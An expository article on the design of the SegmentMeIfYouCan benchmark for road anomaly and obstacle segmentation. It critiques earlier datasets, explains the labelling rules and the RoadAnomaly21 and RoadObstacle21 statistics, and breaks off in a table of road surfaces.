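# The design of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark and its anomaly and obstacle tracks

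## Road anomaly segmentation and its benchmarks before 2021

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a public benchmark for computer-vision systems that interpret street scenes from a car's camera. It measures whether a system can find kinds of objects that its training didn't cover, such as a stray animal or a jet ski. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich released it in 2021 with two test sets, one of 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene and one of 327 images with obstacles on the road ahead. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) argued in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that work on the problem had moved slowly in large part because the existing test sets were poor. Much of the benchmark's design responds to their complaints about those older sets, though not all of the complaints are equally fair.

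### Known classes and unknown objects

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel of an image. A neural network learns to do this from photographs that people have labelled pixel by pixel. For driving, the usual source is Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in European cities whose evaluation uses 19 classes. Six are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train) and two are for people (person and rider). The other eleven make up the setting: sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Most work on road anomalies treats these 19 classes as known and any object that fits none of them as an anomaly.

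The list is closed, and this is where the trouble starts. For each pixel the network computes one number $f_c$ for every class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the numbers into shares:

$$\sigma_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

The shares are all positive and add up to 1, and the pixel gets the class with the largest share. If a toy network with only three classes, road, car and person, computes 0, 1 and 4 for a pixel, the shares are 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936, so the pixel is labeled "person" with 94% confidence. A pixel on a tiger that produces the same three numbers is also labeled "person" with 94% confidence, because there is no fourth share for "none of these". *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a state-of-the-art segmentation network labeling a tiger as a person with high confidence.

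Besides class labels, a method for anomaly segmentation therefore has to produce a score map, which holds one number per pixel, higher where an anomaly is more likely. The simplest score measures the network's uncertainty as 1 minus the largest softmax share, which is 0.064 for the pixel above. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) observed in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* that the uncertain regions in driving scenes tend not to coincide with the unknown objects, so researchers looked for better scores and needed test sets to compare them.

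Benchmarks grade a score map against a ground-truth mask, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to an anomaly. Many pixels in street scenes are hard to label as either anomalous or normal. For example, a Cityscapes photograph has regions that belong to none of the 19 classes but appear in the network's training images, so they are neither clearly known nor clearly new. Such pixels get a third label, void, and are excluded from the scoring. This can change the results considerably. Suppose a method flags 60 pixels, of which 10 lie on the anomaly, 10 on ordinary road and 40 on a void region. Half of the flagged pixels that count are then correct. If the labellers had marked the void region as normal, only one in six would be correct.

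Before the road datasets existed, anomaly detection mostly dealt with whole images. A typical experiment trained a classifier on one collection of small pictures, such as handwritten digits, and tested whether it could tell them from pictures of clothes. WildDash, a 2018 driving benchmark, applied this approach to segmentation, using images that were anomalous as a whole, such as photographs of a beach. Detecting an unknown object that covers a small part of an otherwise ordinary street is a different problem and requires masks that mark the object's pixels.

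### The test sets from 2016 to 2020

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the oldest of the road datasets, for detecting lost cargo and other small hazards with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras whose slightly different views yield distances. Its detector checked whether each small patch of the scene fitted flat ground or an upright surface, regardless of the object's class. The dataset contains 112 video sequences from 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet, a football and a toy car. Every tenth frame is labelled, 2,104 in all. The test set has 1,068 of these frames, from 61 sequences at five locations that are not in the training set. It shows 35 objects, nine of them absent from the training set.

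Lost and Found labels each obstacle with a fine outline and the free road with a coarse one, and leaves the rest of the image unlabeled. For scoring, Pinggera and colleagues drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of obstacle pixels that a method finds against the share of free-road pixels that it wrongly flags. They noted that the curve's main drawback is that objects covering a large area dominate it, so they added a second measure that computes how much of each obstacle the detections cover and compares this with the number of false detections per frame. These detections are Stixels, narrow upright boxes that their kind of stereo software produces. A later survey, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), fairly calls this instance-level approach "very method-specific", since a method that outputs an ordinary score map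 has no Stixels to count.

Three years later, Lis and colleagues also used Lost and Found, but found it too narrow because it showed a limited set of objects in a fairly constrained setting. They created Road Anomaly from 60 web photographs that show animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans or construction equipment on or near a road. They scaled the images to 1280 × 720 pixels, outlined the objects by hand with a semi-automatic tool, and promised to publish the images and labels. They scored methods by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The set is varied for its size, but Giancarlo Di Biase and colleagues left it out of their main experiments in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) because they considered 60 images too few to show that a method generalises.

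Fishyscapes, from the same year, was the first of these projects to run as a full benchmark, with hidden test data and a common ranking. It has three parts. Fishyscapes Static pastes objects into Cityscapes images. The objects come from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and belong to 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes. Their size and position are random, though mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. Static has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images. Fishyscapes Web does the same with objects from recently uploaded web pictures. Blum and colleagues planned a new version every three months, so that every method would be tested on objects added after its submission.

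The third part, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, consists of real photographs. Blum and colleagues relabelled every pixel of images from the 2016 dataset as anomaly, known background or void. They removed sequences in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, thinned out repetitive sequences and dropped images without any object. That left 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images, and the two sets come from separate locations.

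Fishyscapes also dropped the ROC curve, which makes nearly every method look good because normal pixels far outnumber anomalous ones. In the Lost and Found test set, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and free road 15.31%. A method that finds every obstacle pixel but wrongly flags 1% of the road looks almost perfect on a ROC curve, yet its wrong pixels (0.15% of the total) outnumber its right ones. Fishyscapes instead ranks methods by average precision, which falls when many flagged pixels are wrong. It also reports the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags once it has found 95% of the anomalous ones.

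CAOS, short for Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation, also has a synthetic part and a real one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). The synthetic part, StreetHazards, was made with the driving simulator CARLA. Its training images come from three simulated towns, and its test images contain 3D models that the researchers inserted into the scene. There are 250 different models, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), and 1,500 test images, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). The real part, BDD-Anomaly, reuses images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset from the United States. The researchers took out every image that shows a motorcycle, a bicycle or a train and used those images as the test set. The remaining images, used for training,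 contain no labelled examples of these three classes, which therefore count as anomalies.

CAOS has no central scoring service. Research groups download the data and run the evaluation themselves, and they now use different versions of the data. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses 6,280 training, 910 validation and 810 test images for BDD-Anomaly. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses 6,688 training and 361 test images under the same name. Two published BDD-Anomaly scores may therefore come from different test images.

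The last of the five, *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues, 2020), returned to small obstacles on the road. It used data from an electric car driven in India with a camera and a sparse 16-line LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. It defines a small obstacle as an object whose longest side is shorter than the diameter of a car wheel, about 21 inches. The dataset has 2,927 labelled frames from 15 sequences, with 460 frames reserved for testing. The labels are road, small obstacle and off-road, with cars, pedestrians and buildings all counted as off-road. The obstacles have nine sub-classes, including stones, bricks, plastic and dogs. Scoring covered both pixels and whole obstacle instances.

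Here "small obstacle" is a class that the network learns from examples, so the dataset in its original use does not test detection of unknown objects. That use also relies on LiDAR. With the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, Singh and colleagues report an instance detection figure of 0.39 from the camera image alone and 0.60 when LiDAR data from the current and earlier frames are added.

Chan and colleagues compare the real-image datasets and give the following figures for the older ones. A component is a connected group of pixels with the same label, roughly one object. Pixels not counted in either of the two pixel columns are void.

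| Test set | Images | Scenes | Object types | Components | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels | Mean component size (share of image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 373 | 12 | 7 | 165 | 0.23% | 81.13% | 0.13% |
| BDD-Anomaly, test | 810 | 810 | 3 | 1,231 | 0.83% | 81.28% | 0.55% |
| Lost and Found, test | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | 1,864 | 0.12% | 15.31% | 0.08% |
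| Small Obstacle, test | 491 | 2 | 6 | 1,203 | 0.07% | 36.09% | 0.03% |

The objects are tiny. In a 2048 × 1024 Lost and Found image, 0.08% is about 1,700 pixels, or a 41 × 41 pixel square. The normal-pixel column also shows that the task differs between sets. Scoring covers around four fifths of the picture in Fishyscapes and BDD-Anomaly but less than a sixth in Lost and Found.

Some of the table's entries do not match the datasets' own papers. The 373 images for Fishyscapes are almost certainly an error. Blum and colleagues give 100, as do Chan and colleagues in their running text, and the table's other figures fit that number. Its 165 components, at 0.13% of an image each, would cover 0.21% of the pixels in 100 images, close to the stated 0.23%, but only 0.06% in 373. The table lists 1,203 test images for Lost and Found, while the 2016 paper gives 1,068. Later users also work with 1,203,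 so the released version may be larger than the one the paper describes. For Small Obstacle, the table lists 491 test images, while the original paper gives 460.

### How far the charges hold

Two of SegmentMeIfYouCan's four joint first authors had made datasets that the paper criticises. Krzysztof Lis was the first author on Road Anomaly, and Hermann Blum on Fishyscapes. Much of the criticism is therefore self-criticism, which makes it better informed than most, though it is not accurate at every point.

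Chan and colleagues mainly criticize the earlier datasets for their low variety of objects. They count three kinds of anomaly in BDD-Anomaly, which is correct, since its anomalies are by construction motorcycles, bicycles and trains. They count nine types in Lost and Found, but Pinggera and colleagues report 37 obstacle types in the whole dataset and 35 objects in the test part. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* arrives at 42, sorted into groups such as random hazards, "emotional" hazards like animals and toys, and humans. Most likely, the count of nine groups similar objects together, for instance treating all boxes as one type. That is a legitimate way to count, but they claim 31 types for the new obstacle set, and the two figures are comparable only if objects were grouped the same way in both. The counts for Small Obstacle differ less, and nine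 sub-classes in the whole dataset and six in the test part can both be correct.

The complaint about repeated frames is well founded for the two sets of small obstacles. Lost and Found has about 17 labelled test frames per sequence, and Chan and colleagues point to images with the same street, the same obstacle and nearly the same distance. By the table's figures, its 1,203 images come from 13 scenes, or about 93 per scene. Singh and colleagues write that they sampled Small Obstacle more densely around the obstacles, which has the same effect. A method that mistakes one stretch of patched asphalt for an obstacle repeats the mistake in dozens of frames, so the final score is weaker evidence of performance on new streets than the number of images suggests. Both sets also show only clear weather, Lost and Found in Germany and Small Obstacle in India, according to the same comparison.

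Chan and colleagues also write that the images in Fishyscapes and BDD-Anomaly usually come from videos of single scenes. Their own table contradicts this for BDD-Anomaly, listing 810 different scenes in 810 images and conditions that include snow, rain and night. The criticism is partly right for Fishyscapes, which had already thinned out its sequences in 2019 but still has only 12 scenes in its 100 validation images.

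The best-known problem with Lost and Found is that it labels children and bicycles as anomalies, even though both belong to Cityscapes classes. A network that correctly recognises a child as a person gives it a low anomaly score and therefore loses points. Chan and colleagues made a filtered version without these images and without invalid annotations, which reduced the dataset from 1,203 images to 1,043 and from 1,864 components to 1,709.

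Labeling children as obstacles may not have been a fault of Lost and Found. Pinggera and colleagues built the dataset to test obstacle detection, and a child on the road is an obstacle. The label became wrong when others used the data to test for unknown classes. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children two years before SegmentMeIfYouCan appeared. The objection to BDD-Anomaly also depends on how the dataset is used. Chan and colleagues excluded it from their experiments partly because its anomalies also occur in Cityscapes. That is decisive for a network trained on Cityscapes, but it does not apply to one trained on the BDD100K images that the dataset provides for training, because those images contain no bicycles.

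An object is unknown only relative to a training set. Fishyscapes defined anomalies relative to the Cityscapes classes, and BDD-Anomaly defined them relative to its own selection of BDD100K images, but Lost and Found was not built around a class list.

The evidence of labelling errors is concrete but limited. Chan and colleagues reproduce examples from BDD-Anomaly in which ordinary parts of the scene are labelled "train" or "bicycle", but they don't estimate how often this happens. Lis and colleagues had to leave out 17 test frames of Lost and Found because the annotations were missing. They also describe a garbage bin that their method reasonably flagged, but that counted as a false alarm because it wasn't labelled as an obstacle. This was due more to incomplete labels than to wrong ones. The labels in Lost and Found cover only the road and the objects on it, so anyone scoring the full image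 has to treat everything else as normal. Lis and colleagues also ran a second evaluation on the road area alone, because one of the rival methods was trained only to reconstruct road texture. Scores there were higher overall. When the makers of Road Anomaly and their new co-authors reworked it for the 2021 benchmark, they corrected labelling mistakes, removed poor images and added the missing void class.

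Older benchmarks added synthetic objects to increase variety, an approach Chan and colleagues reject as unrealistic. The best evidence for their view is in the Fishyscapes paper. On Fishyscapes Static, the top method, which estimates how unusual a network's internal features are, had an average precision of 62.1%. Dirichlet DeepLab, which retrains the network to represent uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs separately, reached 31.3%. On the real photographs of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the order reversed, with the first method at 4.3% and Dirichlet DeepLab at 34.3%. The absolute figures are not comparable between the two sets because the real objects are much smaller, but the size difference does not easily explain the change of order.

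A second result supports the same conclusion. Between the March and June 2019 versions of Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended objects into the background. The feature-based method's score fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the score of a simpler method, which treats the Cityscapes void regions as training examples of the unknown, rose slightly. Blum and colleagues attributed the fall to the blending. The objects had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blending, but it suggests that part of the March score came from traces of the editing. They had expected this problem and included the Lost and Found part to expose methods that detect pasted pixels instead of anomalies.

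SegmentMeIfYouCan notes that most of the older datasets were fully public but that Fishyscapes kept its test labels private. Blum and colleagues had also given the clearest argument for secrecy. If both the normal images A and the anomalous images B are public, nobody can tell whether a method separates A from everything else or has only learned to separate A from B. Only the first kind of method is useful on a road. Neither paper dwells on the fact that the real-image part of Fishyscapes was only partly secret. Its photographs come from Lost and Found, which was already available for research with its obstacle masks, so a determined participant could have looked up most of the answers. Only the choice of images and the new background labels were hidden.

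Fishyscapes also had the only public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues found. Without one, BDD-Anomaly ended up with two incompatible versions. In 2021 the field had a hidden test and a ranking, but it lacked a hidden test on varied, real and previously unpublished labels.

With the overstatements taken out, these faults remain for a new benchmark to answer:

1. Real photographs showed few kinds of unknown object, between three and nine per test set on the 2021 count, and the one more varied collection, Road Anomaly, had only 60 images.
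2. Lost and Found and Small Obstacle repeated the same few scenes many times, in clear weather and in one country each.
3. The datasets had no common rule for what counts as unknown, so a child, a bicycle or a train could be an anomaly for a network that had learned to recognise it.
4. Labels contained mistakes, and in Lost and Found they left most of the image undescribed, so that scores depended on the area each research group chose to evaluate.
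5. The larger variety of objects in Fishyscapes and StreetHazards came from pasting and simulation, and a method's rank on pasted objects did not carry over to real ones.
6. Developers could tune their methods on public test labels, and even the hidden real-image test of Fishyscapes reused photographs with published obstacle masks.
7. Outside Fishyscapes there was no shared leaderboard, and test sets with the same name differed between papers.
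8. Scores counted pixels, which lets large objects outweigh small ones. Only the two small-obstacle sets also scored objects one by one, and the measure in Lost and Found required a detector that outputs Stixels.

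## The anomaly track and its definition of an unknown object

Chan and colleagues decide whether an object is an anomaly by comparing what it is, rather than how it looks, with the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour that appears in no training image is therefore not an anomaly. They use this test only in the anomaly track, one of the benchmark's two tasks, because it doesn't give a clear result for every object.

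### Why the benchmark has two tasks

One difficulty is that some classes have unclear boundaries. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as their example. Vans are less of a problem than this suggests, because every van has a class in Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced the dataset, counts a van as a car if the driver's cabin and the cargo space form one continuous body, and as a truck if they are separate. Labellers may disagree about which class applies, but the van is a known object either way.

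Rickshaws are harder to classify because no Cityscapes vehicle definition mentions them. The motorcycle class includes mopeds and scooters, and a motor rickshaw has the front end of a scooter but a roofed cabin like that of a small car. One labeller could call it a motorcycle, another a car and a third an unknown vehicle, so whether a method was right to flag it would depend on the labeller.

The other difficulty is that parts of the training images have no usable label. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists 30 classes, but only 19 count in the evaluation. The other 11, including caravans, trailers, bridges and tunnels, are treated as void. Two of the 11 are catch-all classes. "Dynamic" covers movable things such as animals and trash bins, and "static" covers fixed ones such as mountains and street lights.

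Training adjusts a network to reduce the error between its output and the label at each pixel. The 2016 Cityscapes paper excludes void pixels from this error when training its standard networks. If a training image contains a dog labeled void, the network still processes the dog's pixels, but outputting "person" there doesn't count as an error. Chan and colleagues conclude that such regions are not strictly anomalies, since they were present in the training images.

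SegmentMeIfYouCan defines anomalies inconsistently. Its introduction treats as anomalous any object that "strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data", whereas its later definition depends only on the class descriptions. A dog fits none of the classes, so it is an anomaly under the later definition. Under the earlier one, it is not an anomaly if even one Cityscapes image shows a dog, which is likely because the labelling guide provides for animals. The labels in the anomaly track follow the class descriptions, which is more practical because a labeller can check an object against 19 definitions but can't search thousands of photographs for it. "Unknown" in this track therefore means "without a class", and the network may still have seen such an object.

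The second task, obstacle segmentation, avoids both difficulties because it covers anything that stands on the road, whatever its class. A rickshaw in the lane is an obstacle even if nobody can agree on what kind of vehicle it is. The task also has a practical purpose, since an automated car has to detect every hazard on the road ahead, including familiar ones. Chan and colleagues kept the strict anomaly task because a segmentation network cannot correctly classify an object that fits none of its classes, and any system that acts on the network's output has to identify where this happens. In their preprint of April 2021, they called the anomaly track "independent of automated driving", a phrase they later dropped.

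### The labelling rule

The masks in the anomaly track have three labels: anomaly, not anomaly and void. As a sequence of steps, the rule for a region of the image is as follows:

1. If the region fits the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, label it "not anomaly".
2. If it fits none of them but is background matter of little interest in a street scene, such as a mountain, water or a street light, label it "void".
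3. If it is unclear whether it fits a class, for instance because the scene looks very different from those in Cityscapes, label it "void".
4. Label whatever remains "anomaly".

Chan and colleagues write that regions which cannot be clearly assigned to a Cityscapes class are anomalies, and shortly afterwards that ambiguous cases are void. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because an ambiguous region cannot be clearly assigned to a class. They agree only if an anomaly has to lie clearly outside every class, which is the reading used in the steps above.

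The labeller marks a parked delivery van "not anomaly" at the first step because it fits the definition of either a car or a truck.

The benchmark labels the two parts of a street light differently. The pole belongs to the Cityscapes class "pole", so it is "not anomaly". That class excludes anything mounted on the pole that is thicker than the pole itself, and its definition names most street lights as an example. The lamp fits no class, but it is an ordinary part of the street, so the second step makes it void. The labels of the 2019 Road Anomaly dataset, as EPFL describes them, had only the values "background" and "anomaly". Labellers therefore had to either penalise a method for flagging the lamp or reward it for finding an object that is on almost every street.

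The third example is a horse-drawn carriage. *Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides about the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, shows how they labelled such a scene. The carriage and its horses are anomalies because they fit no Cityscapes class and are plainly the objects of interest. Parasols and a chair in the background fit no class either, but they are labelled void. A person riding one of the horses would be labelled "not anomaly", because the Cityscapes class "rider" includes people on horseback.

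The gaps in the carriage, through which the background is visible, are also void. Cityscapes instead counts whatever is visible through a foreground object as part of that object, so a network trained on its masks may have learned to fill such gaps. Because the gaps are void here, a method is not penalized whether it fills them or leaves them open.

A chair outside a café is void, but the same chair in the middle of a lane would presumably be an anomaly. This makes sense for driving, but it means that the label depends on judgement as well as on the class definitions. The treatment of trash cans changed for the same reason. Lis and colleagues counted them as anomalies in 2019, the April 2021 preprint gave them as an example of void, and the final paper drops them from its list of examples.

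The benchmark did not apply its rule for ambiguous cases to rickshaws. Chan and colleagues use them as an example of a fuzzy class boundary, which would make them void, but their appendix lists the rickshaw with the jet ski and the carriage as an anomalous vehicle. Caravans and trailers are also hard to classify. They fit none of the 19 evaluation classes, which suggests "anomaly", but they appear in Cityscapes images and have their own labels there, which suggests "void".

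At least three people reviewed each labelled image, a reasonable safeguard against mistakes like those in BDD-Anomaly. Chan and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, so it is hard to judge whether another team applying the same rule would draw the same masks.

### The 100 images

The test set, RoadAnomaly21, consists of photographs from the web, 68 new and the rest taken from Road Anomaly. The researchers and their assistants gathered them between August 2019 and August 2021, choosing only pictures in the public domain or under an open licence. They resized and cropped each one to 1280 × 720 or 2048 × 1024 pixels and outlined the objects with LabelMe, a public labelling tool. Nobody placed the objects for the test or pasted them in afterwards.

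| Property | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|
| Images | 100 |
| Different scenes | 100 |
| Types of anomalous object | 26 |
| Components | 262 |
| Anomalous pixels | 13.83% |
| Normal pixels | 82.17% |
| Void pixels (the remainder) | 4.00% |
| Mean component size (share of image) | 4.12% |
| Weather | clear, snow |
| Geography | worldwide |

The void share is smaller in RoadAnomaly21 than in Fishyscapes Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly, where it is nearly one fifth. Evaluation on RoadAnomaly21 therefore covers almost the whole image, including buildings, vegetation and sky. But the void area is still more than a quarter as large as the anomalous area, so the choice between "void" and "anomaly" could noticeably affect the results.

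The anomalies are only animals in 59 images, only vehicles in 23, and only other objects, like cones and tents, in 11. The remaining seven images, such as the carriage scene, show both animals and vehicles, so animals appear in 66 of the 100 images.

Chan and colleagues describe the images as a random sample of openly licensed web pictures that show a street scene with at least one anomaly and are of sufficient quality, but they also state that people selected them by hand. Either way, the sample is limited to what people photograph and upload. People are more likely to photograph a cow on a road than a lost exhaust pipe, which probably explains part of the preference for animals. The proportions are therefore a poor guide to what a car is likely to encounter.

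The 262 components also don't correspond one-to-one with objects. Sheep that overlap in the image form one component, and a horse behind a lamp post can form two. *Datasets*, the web page describing the benchmark's data, gives a herd of sheep as an example of an image with many anomalous objects. *OoDIS* (2024), a later benchmark for finding individual anomalous objects, had to relabel RoadAnomaly21 because the original masks do not separate neighbouring objects.

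### Figures that do not agree

The number of components is 262 in most of the paper but 259 in the appendix that analyses results by size. The lower figure is not a misprint, because the eight groups in that analysis, one of 35 components and seven of 32, add up to 259. Chan and colleagues do not explain why three components are missing, but they may have used a slightly different version of the masks. Three components are too few to change any broad result.

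The statements about size differ much more. Chan and colleagues write that the anomalies range from 0.5% to 40% of the image, but the appendix gives the smallest component as 122 pixels and the largest as 883,319. A component of 122 pixels covers 0.006% of a 2048 × 1024 image and 0.013% of an image in the smaller format. Even in the smaller format, 0.5% of the image is 4,608 pixels, nearly 38 times as many.

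The range probably refers to the total anomalous area in each image. The paper's histogram of sizes uses this total as a proxy for object size, and the April preprint cites the histogram right after giving the range. A component of 122 pixels is compatible with a minimum of 0.5% per image as long as the same image contains larger anomalies. It could be a distant animal in a herd, or a hoof visible behind a fence. The upper end of the range also roughly fits, since the largest component covers 42% of a 2048 × 1024 image and "40%" may be rounded.

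This reading resolves the contradiction, but the published sentence is still wrong because it describes the range as the size of individual anomalies. Others have repeated this error, including *Datasets* and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets. Anyone who relies on the sentence would wrongly conclude that the test set has no tiny components.

The average component size in RoadAnomaly21 is also inconsistent with the stated share of anomalous pixels. With 262 components averaging 4.12% of an image each, anomalies should cover 10.8% of an average image, but the stated share is 13.83%. The same calculation for BDD-Anomaly gives 0.84%, close to the stated 0.83%. The two resolutions in RoadAnomaly21 could account for the difference. A 2048 × 1024 image has 2.3 times as many pixels as a 1280 × 720 one, so it has 2.3 times the weight when all pixels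 are pooled. If anomalies cover a greater share of the larger images, the pooled share will be higher than the average per image. The larger images also have more influence on any score that pools pixels.

### What the track fixed and what it left

RoadAnomaly21 has 26 types of object, far more than the seven in Fishyscapes' real photographs and the three in BDD-Anomaly's. No scene appears twice, so a misleading patch of road can lower a method's score only once.

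The common rule is an equally clear improvement because a child or a bicycle can no longer count as an anomaly. It still leaves some doubtful cases, mostly rare vehicles and street furniture, but many of these are labelled void and excluded from the score.

The rule works only for networks trained to recognize the 19 Cityscapes classes and no others. Chan and colleagues recommend training on Cityscapes but let participants use any network and any training data, including outlier data, which are extra images of objects outside the known classes. Photos with labelled sheep would qualify as outlier data, since "sheep" is not a Cityscapes class. A method trained on them could find the sheep in RoadAnomaly21 because it had learned what sheep look like. The sheep would still be labelled unknown in the masks, and the score would not show that the method had trained on sheep.

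Animals appear in two thirds of the images, which is a serious limitation because a method that is good at animals and poor at everything else can still get a respectable overall score. Chan and colleagues partly address this by also reporting separate scores for animals, vehicles and other objects, but the last group has only 11 images, too few for firm conclusions.

The objects are also large. The average component covers 4.12% of the image, more than 30 times the share in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. In a 2048 × 1024 image, that is a square of about 294 × 294 pixels. Photographers tend to fill the frame with the unusual thing they are photographing, whereas a car has to detect it while it is still far away and small. *OoDIS* likewise notes that detecting distant objects early gives the system time to react. RoadAnomaly21 does contain small components, but they contribute very little to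 a pixel-level score.

Every image contains at least one anomaly, so the track does not measure how often a method raises false alarms on streets without one. Suppose a method correctly flags 60,000 anomalous pixels in each image and wrongly flags another 20,000, so that 75% of its flagged pixels are correct. If it behaved the same way on a drive where only one frame in 100 contains an anomaly, it would flag 60,000 pixels correctly and 2 million wrongly per 100 frames, and under 3% of its flagged pixels would be correct. Fishyscapes had the same limitation because Blum and colleagues removed the Lost and Found images without objects.

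The web photographs in RoadAnomaly21 differ from Cityscapes in more than the objects they show. Cityscapes shows 50 cities by day, in good or medium weather, from a camera mounted on a car. RoadAnomaly21 shows streets around the world, taken with many different cameras and sometimes in snow. The Lost and Found images came from the same kind of set-up as Cityscapes, so their main difference from it was the unknown objects.

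The test is still fair after this change, because normal pixels in the same photographs also count, and a method loses points if it flags everything unfamiliar, including foreign buildings and road surfaces. A car driven abroad needs the same robustness. But a low score is hard to interpret. The method may be unable to recognise unknown objects, or it may be one that would recognise them on a German street but makes errors here because the rest of the picture is unfamiliar. The track cannot separate these explanations, because it has neither anomaly-free photographs from the same cameras and countries nor photographs of the same unknown objects in Cityscapes-like scenes.

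## The obstacle track and scoring limited to the drivable area

The obstacle track counts any object on the road ahead as an obstacle, whatever its category, so a labeller doesn't need the 19 Cityscapes definitions to recognise one. The scoring ignores everything beside the road, so it isn't affected by the unfamiliar buildings and plants that complicate the anomaly track's results. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also leaves part of the problem a real car faces untested.

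### The labelling rule

Chan and colleagues describe the task as telling drivable from non-drivable area. The masks again have three labels, and a labeller can assign them in four steps:

1. If a region lies outside the road, label it "void".
2. If it is drivable surface, label it "not obstacle", even if it looks different from the rest of the road.
3. If it is an object that drivable surface visibly surrounds, label it "obstacle", whatever its class.
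4. If it is a gap in an obstacle, label it "void".

The pixels labelled "obstacle" or "not obstacle" form the region of interest, the part of the image that counts towards the score.

Chan and colleagues' slides illustrate the rule with a photograph of a basket on a road. The basket is labelled as obstacle, the road around it as not obstacle, and the background as void. The gap in the basket is also void, as with the carriage in the anomaly track.

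The images measure 1920 × 1080 pixels. On average, 39.08% of the pixels (about 810,000) are normal road and 0.12% (about 2,500) are obstacle. The remaining 61% or so are not scored. Suppose a method flags 2,000 pixels on the basket in the basket photograph, 500 in the gap, 1,000 on a damp patch of road and 20,000 on a hedge. The gap and the hedge are not scored, so two thirds of the flagged pixels that count are correct. If every pixel outside the basket counted as normal, fewer than one in ten flagged pixels would be correct.

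In the anomaly track, labellers mark a region as void, which excludes it from scoring, if it looks so different from Cityscapes that its class is unclear. In the obstacle track, they label a strange road surface, such as a damp patch, "not obstacle", and a method loses points for flagging it. Chan and colleagues expect such errors because cracks and leaves can cause false alarms, and a network that wasn't trained on gravel or wet roads may treat the road itself as an anomaly.

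Labellers also don't take "every object" literally. A fallen leaf is an object surrounded by road, but they count it as part of the road, so some unwritten limit on size or danger must apply. Lost and Found makes this distinction more explicit, as its objects include a group that *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* calls "random non-hazards".

Holes in the road are another unclear case. Chan and colleagues at one point define the task as finding "any non-drivable region on the road", which would include a deep pothole, but their labelling rule covers only objects and treats odd-looking road as drivable. This probably affects no image in the test set, because the researchers placed the obstacles themselves, but anyone who applied the rule to ordinary traffic footage would have to decide how to label holes.

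The rule can be applied directly to the output of a segmentation network by finding the road and flagging every group of non-road pixels inside it. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. The average precision was only 13.4% on the daylight images of their own Road Obstacles dataset, which later became part of the obstacle track, and 42.6% on the road area of the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images. Segmentation networks often label a small unknown object as road, so there are no non-road pixels to flag.

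Their own method instead erases possible obstacles by painting over the road, patch by patch, with texture from the surroundings. A second network then compares the result with the original photograph. The repainting hardly changes plain asphalt but removes an object such as a box. Using the same estimate of the road area, this method reached 84.7% and 84.8%.

### The 327 images

The test set, RoadObstacle21, consists of 222 new photographs and the 105 daylight images from Road Obstacles. Unlike the anomaly track, which uses pictures from the web, it shows objects that the researchers placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed between August 2020 and August 2021. They chose available objects that could plausibly turn up on a street, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a strong European bias in the streets and objects.

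| Property | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|
| Images | 327 |
| Types of obstacle | 31 |
| Components | 388 |
| Obstacle pixels | 0.12% |
| Normal road pixels | 39.08% |
| Void pixels (the remainder) | 60.80% |
| Mean component size (share of image) | 0.10% |
| Smallest and largest component | 18 and 77,435 pixels |

The obstacle track's figures for component size and pixel share are consistent with each other, unlike the anomaly track's. Its 388 components average 0.10% of an image, so obstacles should cover 0.119% of the pixels in the 327 images, which matches the stated share of 0.12%.

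The average obstacle covers about as many pixels as a 46 × 46 square. The largest one takes up 3.7% of its image, less than the average component in RoadAnomaly21. A method can therefore do well in one track and badly in the other because of object size alone.

If every image contains at least one component, at most 61 of the 327 contain two or more, so the typical image shows a single object on an otherwise empty road. Each image shows its obstacles at one distance, and when several images share a scene, the distance changes noticeably between them. Chan and colleagues compare a Lost and Found sequence that supplies 18 test images with a sequence from their own set that supplies at most six.

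Obstacle distances in SegmentMeIfYouCan were judged by eye, and the benchmark publishes only photographs and masks, so a participant can't calculate how far away a stump is when a method first detects it. That distance determines whether a car can stop in time. Component size is a rough substitute for distance, because a nearby toy and a distant stump may cover the same number of pixels.

An appendix sorts the images by road surface:

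| Surface | Images |
|---|---|
| Cracked road with snow around it | 40 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 |
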